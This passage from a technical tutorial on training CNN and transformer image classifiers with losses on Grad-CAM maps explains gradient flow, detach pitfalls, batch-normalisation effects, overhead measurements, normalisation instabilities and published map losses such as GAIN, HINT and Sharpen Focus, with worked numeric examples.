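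This confusion can undermine a comparison. In another forum thread, *About torch.autograd.grad*, a user trained a network that used Grad-CAM to modify its own activations, with and without `.detach()` on the gradient, and found a negligible difference. The code in the thread sets `retain_graph=True` but not `create_graph`, so the gradient was already a constant and `.detach()` had no effect. If the runs differed in nothing else, both used the detached method.

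With a pooled linear head, we don't need the extra backward pass. If `W` contains the head weights and `b` the biases, the channel weights are just the true class's row of `W` divided by Z:

```python
A = backbone(x)
logits = A.mean(dim=(2, 3)) @ W.T + b
alpha = W[t] / (A.shape[2] * A.shape[3])
cam = torch.relu((alpha[:, :, None, None] * A).sum(dim=1))
```

The loss lines stay the same. This is the full method, including the gradient through the channel weights, because `alpha` is an ordinary function of `W`. The mixed second derivative of the logit is 1/Z in every cell, which the division by Z already accounts for. Writing `W[t].detach()` would detach the channel weights but save very little work.

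Longer heads also allow a shortcut, but only for some losses. Fel and colleagues point out that forward-mode differentiation can compute the slope along one direction during a forward pass, without a second backward pass. Grad-CAM normally needs a separate slope for every channel, but a single direction is enough if the loss is a weighted sum of raw-map cells, without the final ReLU. For example, if the loss is the sum of the raw map outside the marked region, we add up each channel's activations outside that region, divide the total by Z, and use the result as the value of every cell of that channel in the direction.

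In the cat example, the totals are 2 and 6, so the entries are 0.5 for the first channel and 1.5 for the second. The cat logit's slope along this direction is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = −0.5. This equals the sum of the three raw-map cells, 0.5 + 0 − 1. This shortcut doesn't work for a loss that requires the ReLU, because the ReLU must be applied to each cell's value separately.

### When the map loss trains nothing

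A common mistake is to take the map from a library made for drawing heatmaps. Such a library may return an image or array with no record of how it computed the values. Someone with this problem asks in *Use gradcam gradients during training* whether PyTorch can keep the gradients while a library handles the tensors, or whether they have to rewrite Grad-CAM themselves.

If the whole map is detached, the map loss acts as a constant, so adding it to the task loss changes the printed total but not the gradient. `loss.backward()` runs without an error because the task loss still has a gradient, and training proceeds as if λ were zero. The printed map loss may still fall, because training on the task loss also changes the maps.

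Rescaling or enlarging the map afterwards doesn't restore the connection. Turning on `requires_grad` for the finished map doesn't either, because PyTorch then records operations only from that point on. Every step from the feature maps to the loss has to use operations that PyTorch can differentiate.

Some mistakes remove only part of the gradient. The feature maps may still be attached when the channel weights are not, in which case the backbone learns from the map but the head doesn't. To find out, we can compute the gradient of `map_loss` alone for one weight in the backbone and one in the head, before calling `loss.backward()`. For a single logit and a ReLU head, the pattern identifies the problem:

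| What the code detaches | Backbone weight | Head weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gradient | Gradient |
| Channel weights | Gradient | None |
| Feature maps, when multiplying | None | Gradient |
| Whole map | None | None |

The test should use an image with a map loss above zero and a head weight that affects the true class's logit. If the graph does not connect the loss to that weight, PyTorch raises an error, or returns `None` with `allow_unused=True`.

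Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, has a Grad-CAM function with a `grad_kwargs` option. Its *Layer Attribution* documentation describes the option as extra arguments for PyTorch's gradient function, so a user can pass `create_graph=True` through it. The test above is still worthwhile, because the option controls only the gradients, and the feature maps also have to stay attached to the computation graph.

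Hooks, the small functions that copy a layer's activations during the forward pass, can also block the gradient, because some hook utilities detach the copy by default. The head still uses the original activations, so predictions look normal even though the map is built from the detached copy.

The opposite mistake stops part of the network from training. In *Retrieve gradient with respect to attention map in Gluon*, the user austin.doolittle describes trying to train on Grad-CAM maps with Gluon, an interface for the MXNet framework. The user called `attach_grad()` on the feature maps while the software was recording the forward pass. This made the gradient available but cut the connection to all earlier layers, so even the task loss could no longer train them. MXNet reported that the first convolutional layer had received no update. When the user moved the call outside the recorded section,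 the error disappeared but the gradient was always zero.

A library's variant of Grad-CAM can also block part of the gradient. If it keeps only positive slopes, as does the Grad-CAM+ code that Lerma and Lucas found, the second channel in the cat example gets a weight of zero and the penalised cell rises from 0.5 to 1. The head weight of −1 then gets no gradient from the map loss, even though making it more negative would strengthen the evidence against "cat".

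Correct code can also give a gradient of zero. If the whole raw map is negative or zero, the final ReLU outputs an all-zero map and blocks the gradient in every cell. In *GradCam*, a forum thread about an all-zero map, a reply suggests that the slopes may be mostly negative and recommends inspecting the slopes and activations separately. When the map is all zero, a penalty on activation outside a region is already zero, but a loss that rewards activation inside the region provides no gradient to increase it. Computing that loss from the raw map avoids the problem. Captum's function returns the raw map unless the user turns on its `relu_attributions` option.

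## What does it cost, and what makes it unstable?

A map loss makes each training step longer and uses more memory. It can also have unwanted effects, such as the optimiser shrinking the whole map instead of moving it. Most of these problems have simple remedies, but few researchers have measured how well the remedies work.

### How much extra work there is

An ordinary training step runs forward and then backward through the network. Etmann counts the operations that carry signals from layer to layer, such as convolutions and matrix multiplications, because they take most of the time. With L layers, the forward pass needs L of these operations, and the backward pass needs only L − 1 because training doesn't use the gradient at the pixels. The total is 2L − 1, or 31 for a network with 16 layers.

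If the loss contains a gradient taken back to the pixels, the total rises to 5L − 2, or 78. For the gradient of a logit in a ReLU network, it falls to 4L − 1, or 63, because differentiating the slopes contributes no gradient to the biases or the activations. One of the passes would therefore carry only zeros, so we can skip it.

Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, measure computation in whole passes through the network. They train the network so that its gradient at the pixels resembles a less noisy "guided" gradient, which blocks negative signals at every ReLU. Each step takes five passes instead of the usual two: one forward, one backward for each gradient, and two more to differentiate the ordinary gradient. The guided gradient needs no further passes because they detach it and use it as a fixed target. Without the guided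 gradient, each step would take four passes, about twice the computation of ordinary training.

Grad-CAM needs much less, because its gradient stops at the chosen feature maps. If the head contains H of the L layers, the extra work is one backward pass through those H layers and one more pass to differentiate it. The software then adds the signals from the task loss and the map loss and carries them back through the network together. By our count, the total is

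$$2L - 1 + 2H$$

VGG-16 has 16 weight layers, three of them in the head, so the total rises from 31 to 37. This overstates the added computation, because fully connected layers are quick to compute. For a 224 × 224 image, they account for about 0.12 billion of the network's 15.5 billion multiplications, so the extra work is less than 1%. Taking the maps from an earlier layer would put computationally heavy convolutions into the head and make the extra passes longer.

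The shortcut for ReLU networks saves little here, because the task loss and the part of the map loss that changes the activations both need the final backward pass anyway. Detaching the channel weights removes the pass that differentiates the slopes, but not the backward pass from the logit.

A map loss also uses more memory. The software stores each layer's activations during the forward pass and ordinarily frees them once the backward pass has used them. With a map loss, it has to keep the head's activations after the first backward pass and also store that pass's intermediate results. This can roughly double the memory for the head but hardly affects the backbone, so using a late layer for the map saves memory as well as time.

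The amount of computation grows if the loss uses maps for several classes, for example to discourage strong maps for the wrong ones. Etmann describes a way to reduce it for a related penalty, which adds up the squared gradients of all the outputs of a ReLU network. The last pass is linear in the signals that enter it, so we can add the signals for all classes and run it once. With 16 layers and 20 classes, this reduces the number of operations from 956 to 671. PyTorch gives the same reduction if we add the losses for all the classes and call `backward()` once, but it then has to store the intermediate results for every class at the same time. Etmann's algorithm avoids this by deleting each class's intermediate results before starting on the next.

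Leaving out the gradient also avoids the extra passes. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) applies its loss to the plain average of the feature maps across channels. This improved the placement of the averaged activations in three CNNs, but significantly improved the Grad-CAM maps in only one of them, ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T, a newer CNN, had the best Grad-CAM localisation of the CNNs tested, at 0.877 on real data, and its score was identical with and without the loss. A plain average gives every channel the same weight regardless of how much it counts towards the class, so a loss on that average is a poor substitute for one on the Grad-CAM map.

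### One backward pass for the whole batch

The Grad-CAM formula describes one image and one logit, so a direct implementation runs a separate backward pass for every image in the batch. Hundal and colleagues point out that this quickly becomes too slow, so they run one backward pass from the sum of the true-class logits, as the earlier PyTorch code does.

To see why this works, write y_b for the true-class logit of image b, and A_b for its feature maps. Suppose that no image's logit depends on another image's feature maps:

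$$\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial A_{b'}} = 0 \quad\text{whenever } b \neq b'$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for any image b′

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{b'}}\sum_b y_b = \sum_b\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial A_{b'}} = \frac{\partial y_{b'}}{\partial A_{b'}}$$

Every term except the image's own is zero, so the single pass gives each image the same slopes as a separate pass would. This is true for any values of the network's weights, so the slopes' derivatives with respect to those weights are also the same, and so is the training gradient.

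Hundal and colleagues describe this as reducing the computation from O(B) to O(1), where B is the batch size. The number of passes does fall from B to one, but that one pass still has to process B images. It saves work because a backward pass from one logit in a batch usually processes arrays for the whole batch, with zeros for all the other images. With a batch of 32, the separate passes do about 32 times as much work.

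### When batch normalisation mixes the images

The proof can fail when a network uses batch normalisation. During training, the layer normalises each channel by subtracting its mean over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Each output therefore depends on every image in the batch.

Consider a batch normalisation layer followed directly by a pooled linear head. To keep the example short, use one channel and one cell per image, and ignore everything except the subtraction of the average. Let x_b be the activation for image b, and w_b the head weight for that image's true class. The logit is then

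$$y_b = w_b\left(x_b - \frac{1}{B}\sum_a x_a\right)$$

and the slope of the summed logits with respect to x_{b′} is

$$w_{b'} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b w_b$$

In the summed pass, each image's slope therefore depends on how far its class's head weight is from the batch average. In a batch of 16 cats and 16 dogs, with head weights of 2 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the average is 1.25, so the slope is 0.75 for each cat and −0.75 for each dog. Separate passes would give about 1.94 and 0.48, so summing reverses the sign for the dogs. If every image belonged to the same class, all the slopes would be zero and the maps would be blank. A ReLU after the normalisation would prevent this exact cancellation, but the images would still affect one another.

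Only normalisation between the chosen feature maps and the logit causes this problem. Batch normalisation earlier in the backbone does not, because it mixes the images before the software computes the gradients, and that computation takes the resulting feature maps as given. Hundal and colleagues state that the whole model must process each image independently, which is stricter than their formula requires.

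In ResNet, the last convolution is followed by batch normalisation, the addition of a shortcut connection, and a ReLU. Only pooling and a linear layer come after that. The proof holds if we take the feature maps after the ReLU, but not if we take them straight from the last convolution. Hundal and colleagues use the "final convolutional layer" and specify the exact position only in their code. The position also matters in DenseNet-121, which has a batch normalisation layer between its last block and the pooling. ConvNeXt and most transformers use layer normalisation, which doesn't cause this problem because it rescales each image separately.

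The simplest remedy is to take the maps after the last batch normalisation layer. We can also switch the head's normalisation layers to evaluation mode, where they use stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, although this changes the network's predictions during training. We can check a network by computing the gradient of one image's logit with respect to the whole batch of feature maps. If the gradient is nonzero for any other image's maps, the images are mixed.

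### The measured overhead

Hundal and colleagues compared the training time of six networks with and without their map loss. They used batches of 32 images and gave each run its own NVIDIA L40S graphics card. The table shows how much time the loss added:

| Network | Breast ultrasound | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 51.2% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 29.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
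| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| SwinV2-T | 52.2% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| MaxViT-T | 60.5% | 69.2% | 68.9% |

The paper describes the overhead as negligible for lightweight models such as ResNet and moderate for bigger ones such as MaxViT. But model size can't fully explain the overhead, because EfficientNet-B0's training time rose by up to 72.6% even though it has fewer than half as many weights as ResNet-18.

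The path from the logit to the feature maps doesn't explain the gap either. ConvNeXt-T has only pooling, layer normalisation and a linear layer after its last stage, and these should add almost nothing. In ViT-B/16, the logits come from the class token, so the gradient has to go back through at least one attention block. But that is one block out of 12, so we would expect an overhead of about 8%, not 63%.

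The figures look more like the overhead of a second backward pass through the whole network. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. An ordinary step therefore takes about as long as three forward passes, and a second full backward pass would add two more, or 67%. Most of the figures in the table are close to this. Code can trigger such a pass by calling `score.backward()` instead of requesting only the gradient at the feature maps. ResNet-18 might show little overhead because the graphics card is idle much of the time while images load, and the extra work can run then.

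This is our guess from the timings. If it is right, most of the overhead is avoidable. Profiling one training step with the published code would test it. Until then, the table shows the overhead of one implementation, which may be far more than the method requires.

### Jumps when a ReLU switches

When a ReLU in the head switches on or off, the channel weights jump, as in the earlier example where the map dropped from 6 to 0. An update meant to reduce the loss slightly can therefore change it a lot.

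Etmann argues that this matters less than it might seem, because the optimiser uses an average over a batch. A larger batch has more jumps, but each one changes the average less. If one image has the drop from 6 to 0, the average falls by about 0.19 in a batch of 32 and by about 0.02 in a batch of 256.

Etmann illustrated this with the small network he had trained to approximate a sine curve, computing a gradient penalty for a batch of 256 points as he varied one weight. The jumps were still visible but lay close together, so the average was almost smooth. He thinks this explains why gradient penalties work in practice even with ReLU networks. The evidence is only suggestive, since his network had 61 parameters and took a single number as input. VGG-16 has 8,192 hidden units in its head alone, and people often train on image batches much smaller than 256.

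A pooled linear head has no ReLUs to switch on or off, so its channel weights don't jump. The backbone's ReLUs can still switch, but the feature maps change continuously when they do. The simplest way to avoid jumps is therefore to choose a network with such a head and take the maps just before the pooling.

### Reducing curvature

For longer heads, we can replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, the smooth curve described earlier. This removes the jumps but adds curvature, so the slopes change gradually with the activations. The second derivative of SoftPlus is at most β/4, where β sets its sharpness, so it can reach 2.5 when β is 10 but only 0.25 when β is 1.

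*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* gives a limit on how far a gradient can move. If the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is never more than H\*, then moving the input along a path of length d changes the gradient by at most H\*d. The paper is about changes to the pixels, but the same limit applies to the head of a classifier if we treat the activations as its input. It then limits how much the slopes can change when an update to the backbone moves the activations. It doesn't cover changes to the head's own weights.

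For a fully connected network with L layers and SoftPlus, the paper shows that

$$H^* \le \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\left(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\|W^{(l)}\|^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|\right)$$

where ‖W^(l)‖ is the Frobenius norm of the weights in layer l. If a head has three layers with the same norm n, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{\beta}{4}\left(n^4+n^5+n^6\right)$$

Halving β halves this limit on the curvature. Reducing every layer's norm by 10% lowers the limit by between 34% and 47%, which is why weight decay can help. The actual curvature may be far below the limit. As β grows and SoftPlus approaches ReLU, the limit grows to infinity, but the paper derives another version for ReLU that depends only on the weights.

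The experiments used a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers added slight noise to each picture and measured how closely the gradient with respect to the pixels matched the gradient for the original picture. The average correlation was 0.32 for the original ReLU network and rose to 0.73 when they combined weight decay, SoftPlus with β = 10 and a penalty on the Hessian.

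These remedies can reduce accuracy when applied too strongly. Moderate weight decay improved accuracy, but a decay coefficient of 0.01 or more reduced it sharply. SoftPlus with β = 5 or 10 was about as accurate as ReLU, and smaller values of β were slightly less accurate. A strong Hessian penalty also reduced accuracy. The researchers estimated the Hessian's size from random directions because computing it exactly would need a backward pass for every pixel.

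None of these networks was trained on a Grad-CAM map, so the results support smoothing only indirectly. Weight decay and SoftPlus with a moderate β add little enough computation to be worth trying. The Hessian penalty is harder to justify because training on it requires third derivatives.

### Changing the map's size instead of its position

Weight decay also shrinks the logits, and the map shrinks with them. A loss on the map's actual values can push the optimiser towards smaller logits too.

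In the two-channel example, the dog map is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.75\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose the picture shows a dog in the bottom-right cell, and the penalty is the sum of the other three cells, 1.25. Halving all the head weights halves the whole map, so the penalty falls to 0.625 even though the evidence is in the same places. The network becomes less confident, and its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.387 to 0.523, but the total loss still falls if λ is above about 0.22.

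A loss that rewards activation inside the marked region can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the loss is the average map value outside the region minus the average inside. Once the inside average is larger, doubling all the logits doubles the difference, so the map loss can fall without limit. Hundal and colleagues use a loss of this form but keep the map's values between 0 and 1, which keeps the loss between −1 and 1.

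The usual way to keep the values in this range is to divide the map by its maximum. This removes the effect of the logits' size, but it creates a problem when the brightest cell is in the wrong place. Take the map

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

and suppose only the top-left cell is allowed. After we divide by 2, the three penalised cells add up to 1.5. If the misplaced peak rises from 2 to 2.5, it is still 1 after rescaling, but the other misplaced cell falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss drops to 1.4, so the optimiser has a reason to make the misplaced peak brighter.

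Adding a reward for the allowed cell doesn't always help. With Hundal and colleagues' loss, raising the peak correctly increases the loss in this example, but it would reduce the loss if the allowed cell were 0.2 instead of 0.5. The gradient can therefore point the wrong way when the correct region is dark, which is when we most need it to be right. We could detach the maximum, but the gradient would then push the optimiser to shrink the map even though doing so would no longer reduce the loss.

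Dividing by the map's total works better for a penalty on misplaced activation. The loss is then the share of the map outside the allowed region, which is 3/3.5, or 86%, in the example. Raising the misplaced peak to 2.5 increases it to 87.5%. Raising a penalised cell never reduces this loss, and raising an allowed cell never increases it. Scaling down all the map's values by the same factor has no effect.

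Any such division makes the gradient larger for fainter maps. If a map becomes 100 times fainter, its rescaled version stays the same, but the gradient of the loss with respect to each original value becomes 100 times larger. A few faint maps can therefore dominate the batch's gradient.

An all-zero map is worse, because dividing it by its maximum or total gives 0/0. The result is "not a number", which spreads through the loss and the gradients to the network's weights. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this, but a constant that is too small does little for maps that are almost zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁸ and a maximum of 10⁻⁶, the slopes are still close to a million. It is safer to leave an image out of the map loss when its map's maximum is below a chosen threshold.

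Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value and then divides by the range, which makes it unstable when a map is nearly even. If three cells are 1.00 and one is 1.01, the scaled map has three 0s and a 1, so a 1% difference looks like complete concentration in one cell. Dividing by the range of 0.01 also multiplies gradients by about 100. If the map is perfectly even, the calculation is again 0/0. When the lowest value is already zero, as is common after Grad-CAM's final ReLU, min-max scaling is the same as dividing by the maximum.

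Papers don't always give enough detail to tell which of these problems apply. Hundal and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the number of channels because they found this gave more accurate maps. Dividing by the maximum afterwards would cancel that factor, except for the effect of any small constant added to the denominator. The paper gives no formula for scaling the values to between 0 and 1, so we can't tell why the factor helped.

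### Cells that give no gradient

A loss that rewards activation inside a region can't directly raise a cell whose raw value is negative, because Grad-CAM's final ReLU blocks the gradient. The cell may still rise if gradients from other cells or the task loss change the same channel weights.

Besides computing the reward from the raw map, we can replace the final ReLU with SoftPlus during training. With β = 1, a raw value of −1 becomes 0.31 and has a slope of 0.27, so the cell can still receive a gradient. However, cells with evidence against the class then contribute a little to the map. This changes only the last step of Grad-CAM, so it doesn't alter the classifier or add curvature to its head.

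A hard threshold blocks the gradient almost everywhere, as in the printed loss from the chest radiograph study. Hundal and colleagues avoid this by using a threshold only after training, when they count cells above 0.7 to measure overlap. If the loss itself needs a threshold t, we can use a sigmoid:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-t)/\tau}}$$

Here m is the cell's value and τ sets how gradual the change is. With τ = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 at the threshold and 0.07 for a cell that is 0.5 away. A smaller τ approximates a hard threshold more closely, but gives distant cells an even smaller gradient.

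### When to start and how much weight to give the map

Early in training, the network can't yet recognise the classes well, so its maps are a poor guide to what it will eventually use. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) gives this reason for delaying its use of Grad-CAM maps. It uses the maps to guide changes to the network's feature maps during training, not in a loss, but the same concern applies to a map loss.

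*Learning To Focus* (2026) uses a warm-up for a loss on Grad-CAM maps of medical images. It trains on the task loss alone for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training data, and then gradually increases λ to its maximum. If W is the length of the warm-up and R the length of the increase, a linear version of this schedule for epoch e is

$$\lambda(e)=\lambda_{\max}\,\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{e-W}{R}\right)\right)$$

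With W = 10 and R = 20, λ reaches half its maximum at epoch 20. Increasing λ gradually avoids a sudden change in the loss, and the warm-up skips computing the maps in the early epochs.

A warm-up isn't always necessary. Hundal and colleagues kept λ at 1 for all 500 epochs, and their maps overlapped the annotations better than those from ordinary training in all 18 combinations of network and dataset. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the backbones produced useful features from the start. A network with random starting weights may need a warm-up. During the warm-up, though, the network may learn to rely on the wrong region and then have to unlearn it.

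There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests a warm-up, smoothed ReLUs in the head or detached channel weights by training the same network on the same Grad-CAM loss with and without the change. The case for each therefore rests on the mathematics and on experiments with other kinds of loss.

If λ is too large, the map loss can work against the classifier. In the earlier one-step example with a picture of a cat, a λ above about 2 would make the optimiser reduce both head weights for "cat", even though the network had wrongly predicted "dog".

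Torres Figueroa and colleagues found that λ had little effect on accuracy in their method. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with eight values of λ from 0.001 to 10. Accuracy stayed between 72.5% and 73.7% with no clear trend, compared with 73.4% without the extra loss. But their target was a cleaner version of the network's own gradient, so the network could match it without changing what it relied on. We expect λ to matter more when the target is a human annotation that conflicts with the features that best predict the label.

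Values of λ from other papers are a poor guide, so it is better to compare the gradients of the task loss and the weighted map loss at the same layer, such as the last one in the backbone. If the weighted map loss has a much larger gradient, λ is probably too high. The comparison is worth repeating during training because the task loss's gradient usually shrinks as the network learns, so a λ that was safe at the start can become too large.

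## Which losses have been put on these maps, and what did they achieve?

Researchers have used map losses to control where a map falls, how much of the picture it covers and how closely it matches another map. Most of these losses date from 2018 to 2022 and were tested on networks that are now old, such as VGG. In 2026, Hundal and colleagues ran a larger test that included newer networks. Each loss has at least one degenerate solution, a way for the optimiser to reach a low loss without making the network use better evidence.

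### Where the map should fall

The simplest loss penalises whatever the map highlights outside a marked region. Let H be the map with its values scaled to between 0 and 1, and let M be a mask with 1 in each relevant cell and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the average map value outside the mask:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}(1-M_{ij})}$$

A pretrained vision-language model can produce the mask, so people don't have to draw it. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) gives such a model the class names or a short description of the task. The model turns that text into a map for each training picture, and the loss compares the classifier's own map with it. *PARIC* (2025) takes its reference map from CLIP. To account for CLIP's uncertainty, it samples several versions of the vectors that represent the picture and the text, computes a Grad-CAM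 map from each, and uses the mean or median map as the reference.

Hundal and colleagues object that both methods only suppress activation outside the region. An all-zero map gets a perfect score under such a loss, as does a map that has shrunk to one cell inside the mask. To test this, they took segmentation masks of pets and flowers, altered each mask by increasing amounts, and treated the altered copy as if it were a network's map. The suppress-only loss rose steadily when they enlarged the copy beyond the mask's edge, but did not change when they shrank it. When they shifted the copy, the average rank correlation between the size of the shift and the loss was 0.50, compared with 0.97 or 0.98 for a loss that also rewards activation inside the mask.

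They trained no networks for this test, so it shows how the formulas behave, not how well the methods work. Ignoring a shrinking map can be right, as with the two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour.

A loss can also use people's judgements of which regions matter more, without fixing a boundary. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, applied this idea to visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture. Their network receives the picture as a set of boxes from an object detector, each with its own list of features. They therefore compute one importance value per box instead of a Grad-CAM map. For box r, with features P_i^r, and the score o of the correct answer, the importance is

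$$\alpha^r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P_i^r}$$

The human ranking comes from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. A box ranks high if people sharpened the area inside it more than the area outside. The loss then adds up the differences in importance over S, the set of pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order:

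$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S}\left|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\right|$$

This loss is zero if every box has the same importance, including an importance of zero, so a network that ignores the picture and answers from the question alone would satisfy it. Only the task loss discourages this, and many answers are easy to guess from the wording of the question.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the method, HINT, on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport...?" in training and "volleyball" in testing. With human rankings for about 6% of the data, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. On the standard version of the dataset, it rose only from 62.9% to 63.4%.

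They also applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, which determine how much of each box's features reaches the later layers. Accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They argue that the later layers may not use the features that the attention weights select, while the gradient of the answer's score also depends on those layers. To support this, they hid one box at a time and measured the change in the score. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient importances but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

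The gain on VQA-CP was uneven, though. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3% on yes/no questions and by about three points on other questions, but fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on number questions. A loss that only made the model less likely to give the most common training answer could also help most with yes/no questions, which have just one other answer. The correlation between the importances and the human rankings also remained weak, rising from −0.09 to 0.18 on the standard dataset. In image captioning, a quality score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a split with unfamiliar combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard split.

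### How much of the picture the map should cover

A classifier needs only enough evidence to choose a label, so its map often covers just the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. This is a drawback for people who want to use the maps as rough outlines for training a segmentation network. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, introduced a loss that spreads the map over the rest of the object. Their method, GAIN, erases the highlighted region from the picture I and runs the same network on what remains:

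$$I^{*c} = I - T(A^c)\odot I,\qquad T(A^c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega(A^c-\sigma)}}$$

Here A^c is the Grad-CAM map for class c, enlarged to the size of the picture. The function T is a sigmoid used as a smooth threshold at σ, and ω sets its sharpness. If s^c is the network's score for class c, and the picture contains n labelled classes, the loss is

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s^c(I^{*c})$$

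If the map covers only the dog's face, the network may still recognise the dog from its legs once the face is erased, which gives a high loss. The optimiser can lower the loss by extending the map to the legs, using only ordinary class labels. But a map that covers the entire picture also gives a low loss, because it erases everything. The network might also learn to recognise erased patches and lower its score whenever it sees them.

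Li and colleagues trained a VGG network with GAIN on 10,582 PASCAL VOC pictures and used its maps to train a separate segmentation network. The overlap with the true outlines was 55.3%, compared with 50.7% for the same segmentation method without GAIN. They then added the squared difference between the map and a segmentation mask to the loss. The overlap rose to 58.3% with masks for 200 pictures and to 60.5% with masks for 1,464.

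They also tested whether the loss changed what the classifier relied on. Boats in PASCAL VOC usually appear on water, so Li and colleagues collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats from the internet. The table shows how often each network was right about whether the picture contained a boat:

| Training | Boat without water | Water without boat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
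| Ordinary | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| Erasing loss | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| Erasing loss and 9 boat masks | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| Erasing loss and 78 boat masks | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The erasing loss alone helped mainly with pictures of empty water. Li and colleagues suggest that it taught the network to use both the boat and the water, so water by itself was no longer enough to predict a boat. If so, the map spread onto the water, which had misled the network. The network needed the masks to separate boats from water.

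Li and colleagues also trained a network to tell which way an industrial camera was facing, using 700 pictures. Without guidance, accuracy was close to 100% on similar pictures but close to 50%, or chance, when the viewpoint and background changed. Adding boxes around the informative gaps and markers in 40 training pictures raised accuracy to 100% on both test sets. Both experiments tested predictions on pictures where the shortcut fails, which gives stronger evidence than a better map would. But the test sets were small, and Li and colleagues chose the pictures themselves.

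Schöttl wanted the opposite kind of map. He assumed that a decision is easier to interpret when the map is small and sharp, so he penalised its entropy, a measure of how widely its values are spread. After dividing each value by the map's total to get shares m_ij, the loss is

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\ln m_{ij}$$

In the two-channel example, the cat map has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50. The entropy would be 1.39 if the map were spread evenly over all four cells, and zero if everything were in one cell. This loss uses no annotation, so that cell can be anywhere, and a network that recognised dogs from one patch of grass would minimise it.

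Schöttl's ResNet-50 comparison used objects cropped from PASCAL VOC and a large entropy weight of 100. With the entropy loss, the highlighted area shrank by about 20% on average, and accuracy was slightly lower. In the dog picture mentioned earlier, the map became more concentrated on the snout and eyes. The ratio of its highest value to its lowest rose from 1.3 under ordinary training to 2.1 with the entropy loss, so the map was still far from a single bright spot.

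Each epoch took 8 minutes 22 seconds instead of 4 minutes 35 seconds. Only pooling and two small dense layers came after the feature maps in the network, so most of this extra time was probably avoidable.

Schöttl counts the map's concentration on the snout and eyes as an improvement, whereas Li and colleagues would consider the map incomplete. The wider map that Li and colleagues prefer is more useful for outlining objects. When the goal is to explain a classification, a wider or narrower map is better only if it matches the area the network relies on.

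### How the map should relate to another map

Some losses compare a network's map with a second map, so they need no marked regions. The second map can come from another class, another explanation method or an earlier version of the network.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sharpen Focus*, noticed that when VGG-19 misclassified a picture, the map for the wrong class often overlapped heavily with the map for the right one. They penalise this overlap. Let A^T be the map for the true class and A^C the map for the most probable wrong class:

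$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{2\sum_{i,j}\min(A^T_{ij},A^C_{ij})\,K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(A^T_{ij}+A^C_{ij}\right)}$$

K is a soft mask that keeps the cells where the true class's last-layer map is above 55% of its maximum, so that background noise counts for less. A second term pushes an earlier layer's map to stay within the same area. Both terms need only class labels.

The separation loss can fall to zero without any change in the predictions, because the maps come from single logits. In the two-channel example, the cat and dog maps are

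$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.75\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

If we leave out the mask K, the loss is 2 × 1 / 4.75, or 0.42. Now subtract 0.5 from both of the head's weights for "cat" and from both of its weights for "dog". As in the earlier examples, the probabilities stay the same, but the maps become

$$\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0&0.25\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

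These maps no longer overlap, so the loss is zero. Separating the maps also doesn't guarantee that the true class's map covers the object. The loss would be just as low if the map for "dog" covered the grass and the map for "cat" covered the dog.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains on all five of their datasets: 0.9 percentage points on ImageNet, 1.6 on Caltech-256, 3.3 on CIFAR-100, 4.8 on the CUB-200 birds and 5.7 on PASCAL VOC. These gains combine the effects of both terms and a change to Grad-CAM, which was to keep only the positive gradients. Lerma and Lucas later called this method Grad-CAM+. Wang and colleagues rejected Grad-CAM++ because they expected its higher derivatives to take too long to compute, although the usual code doesn't compute them.

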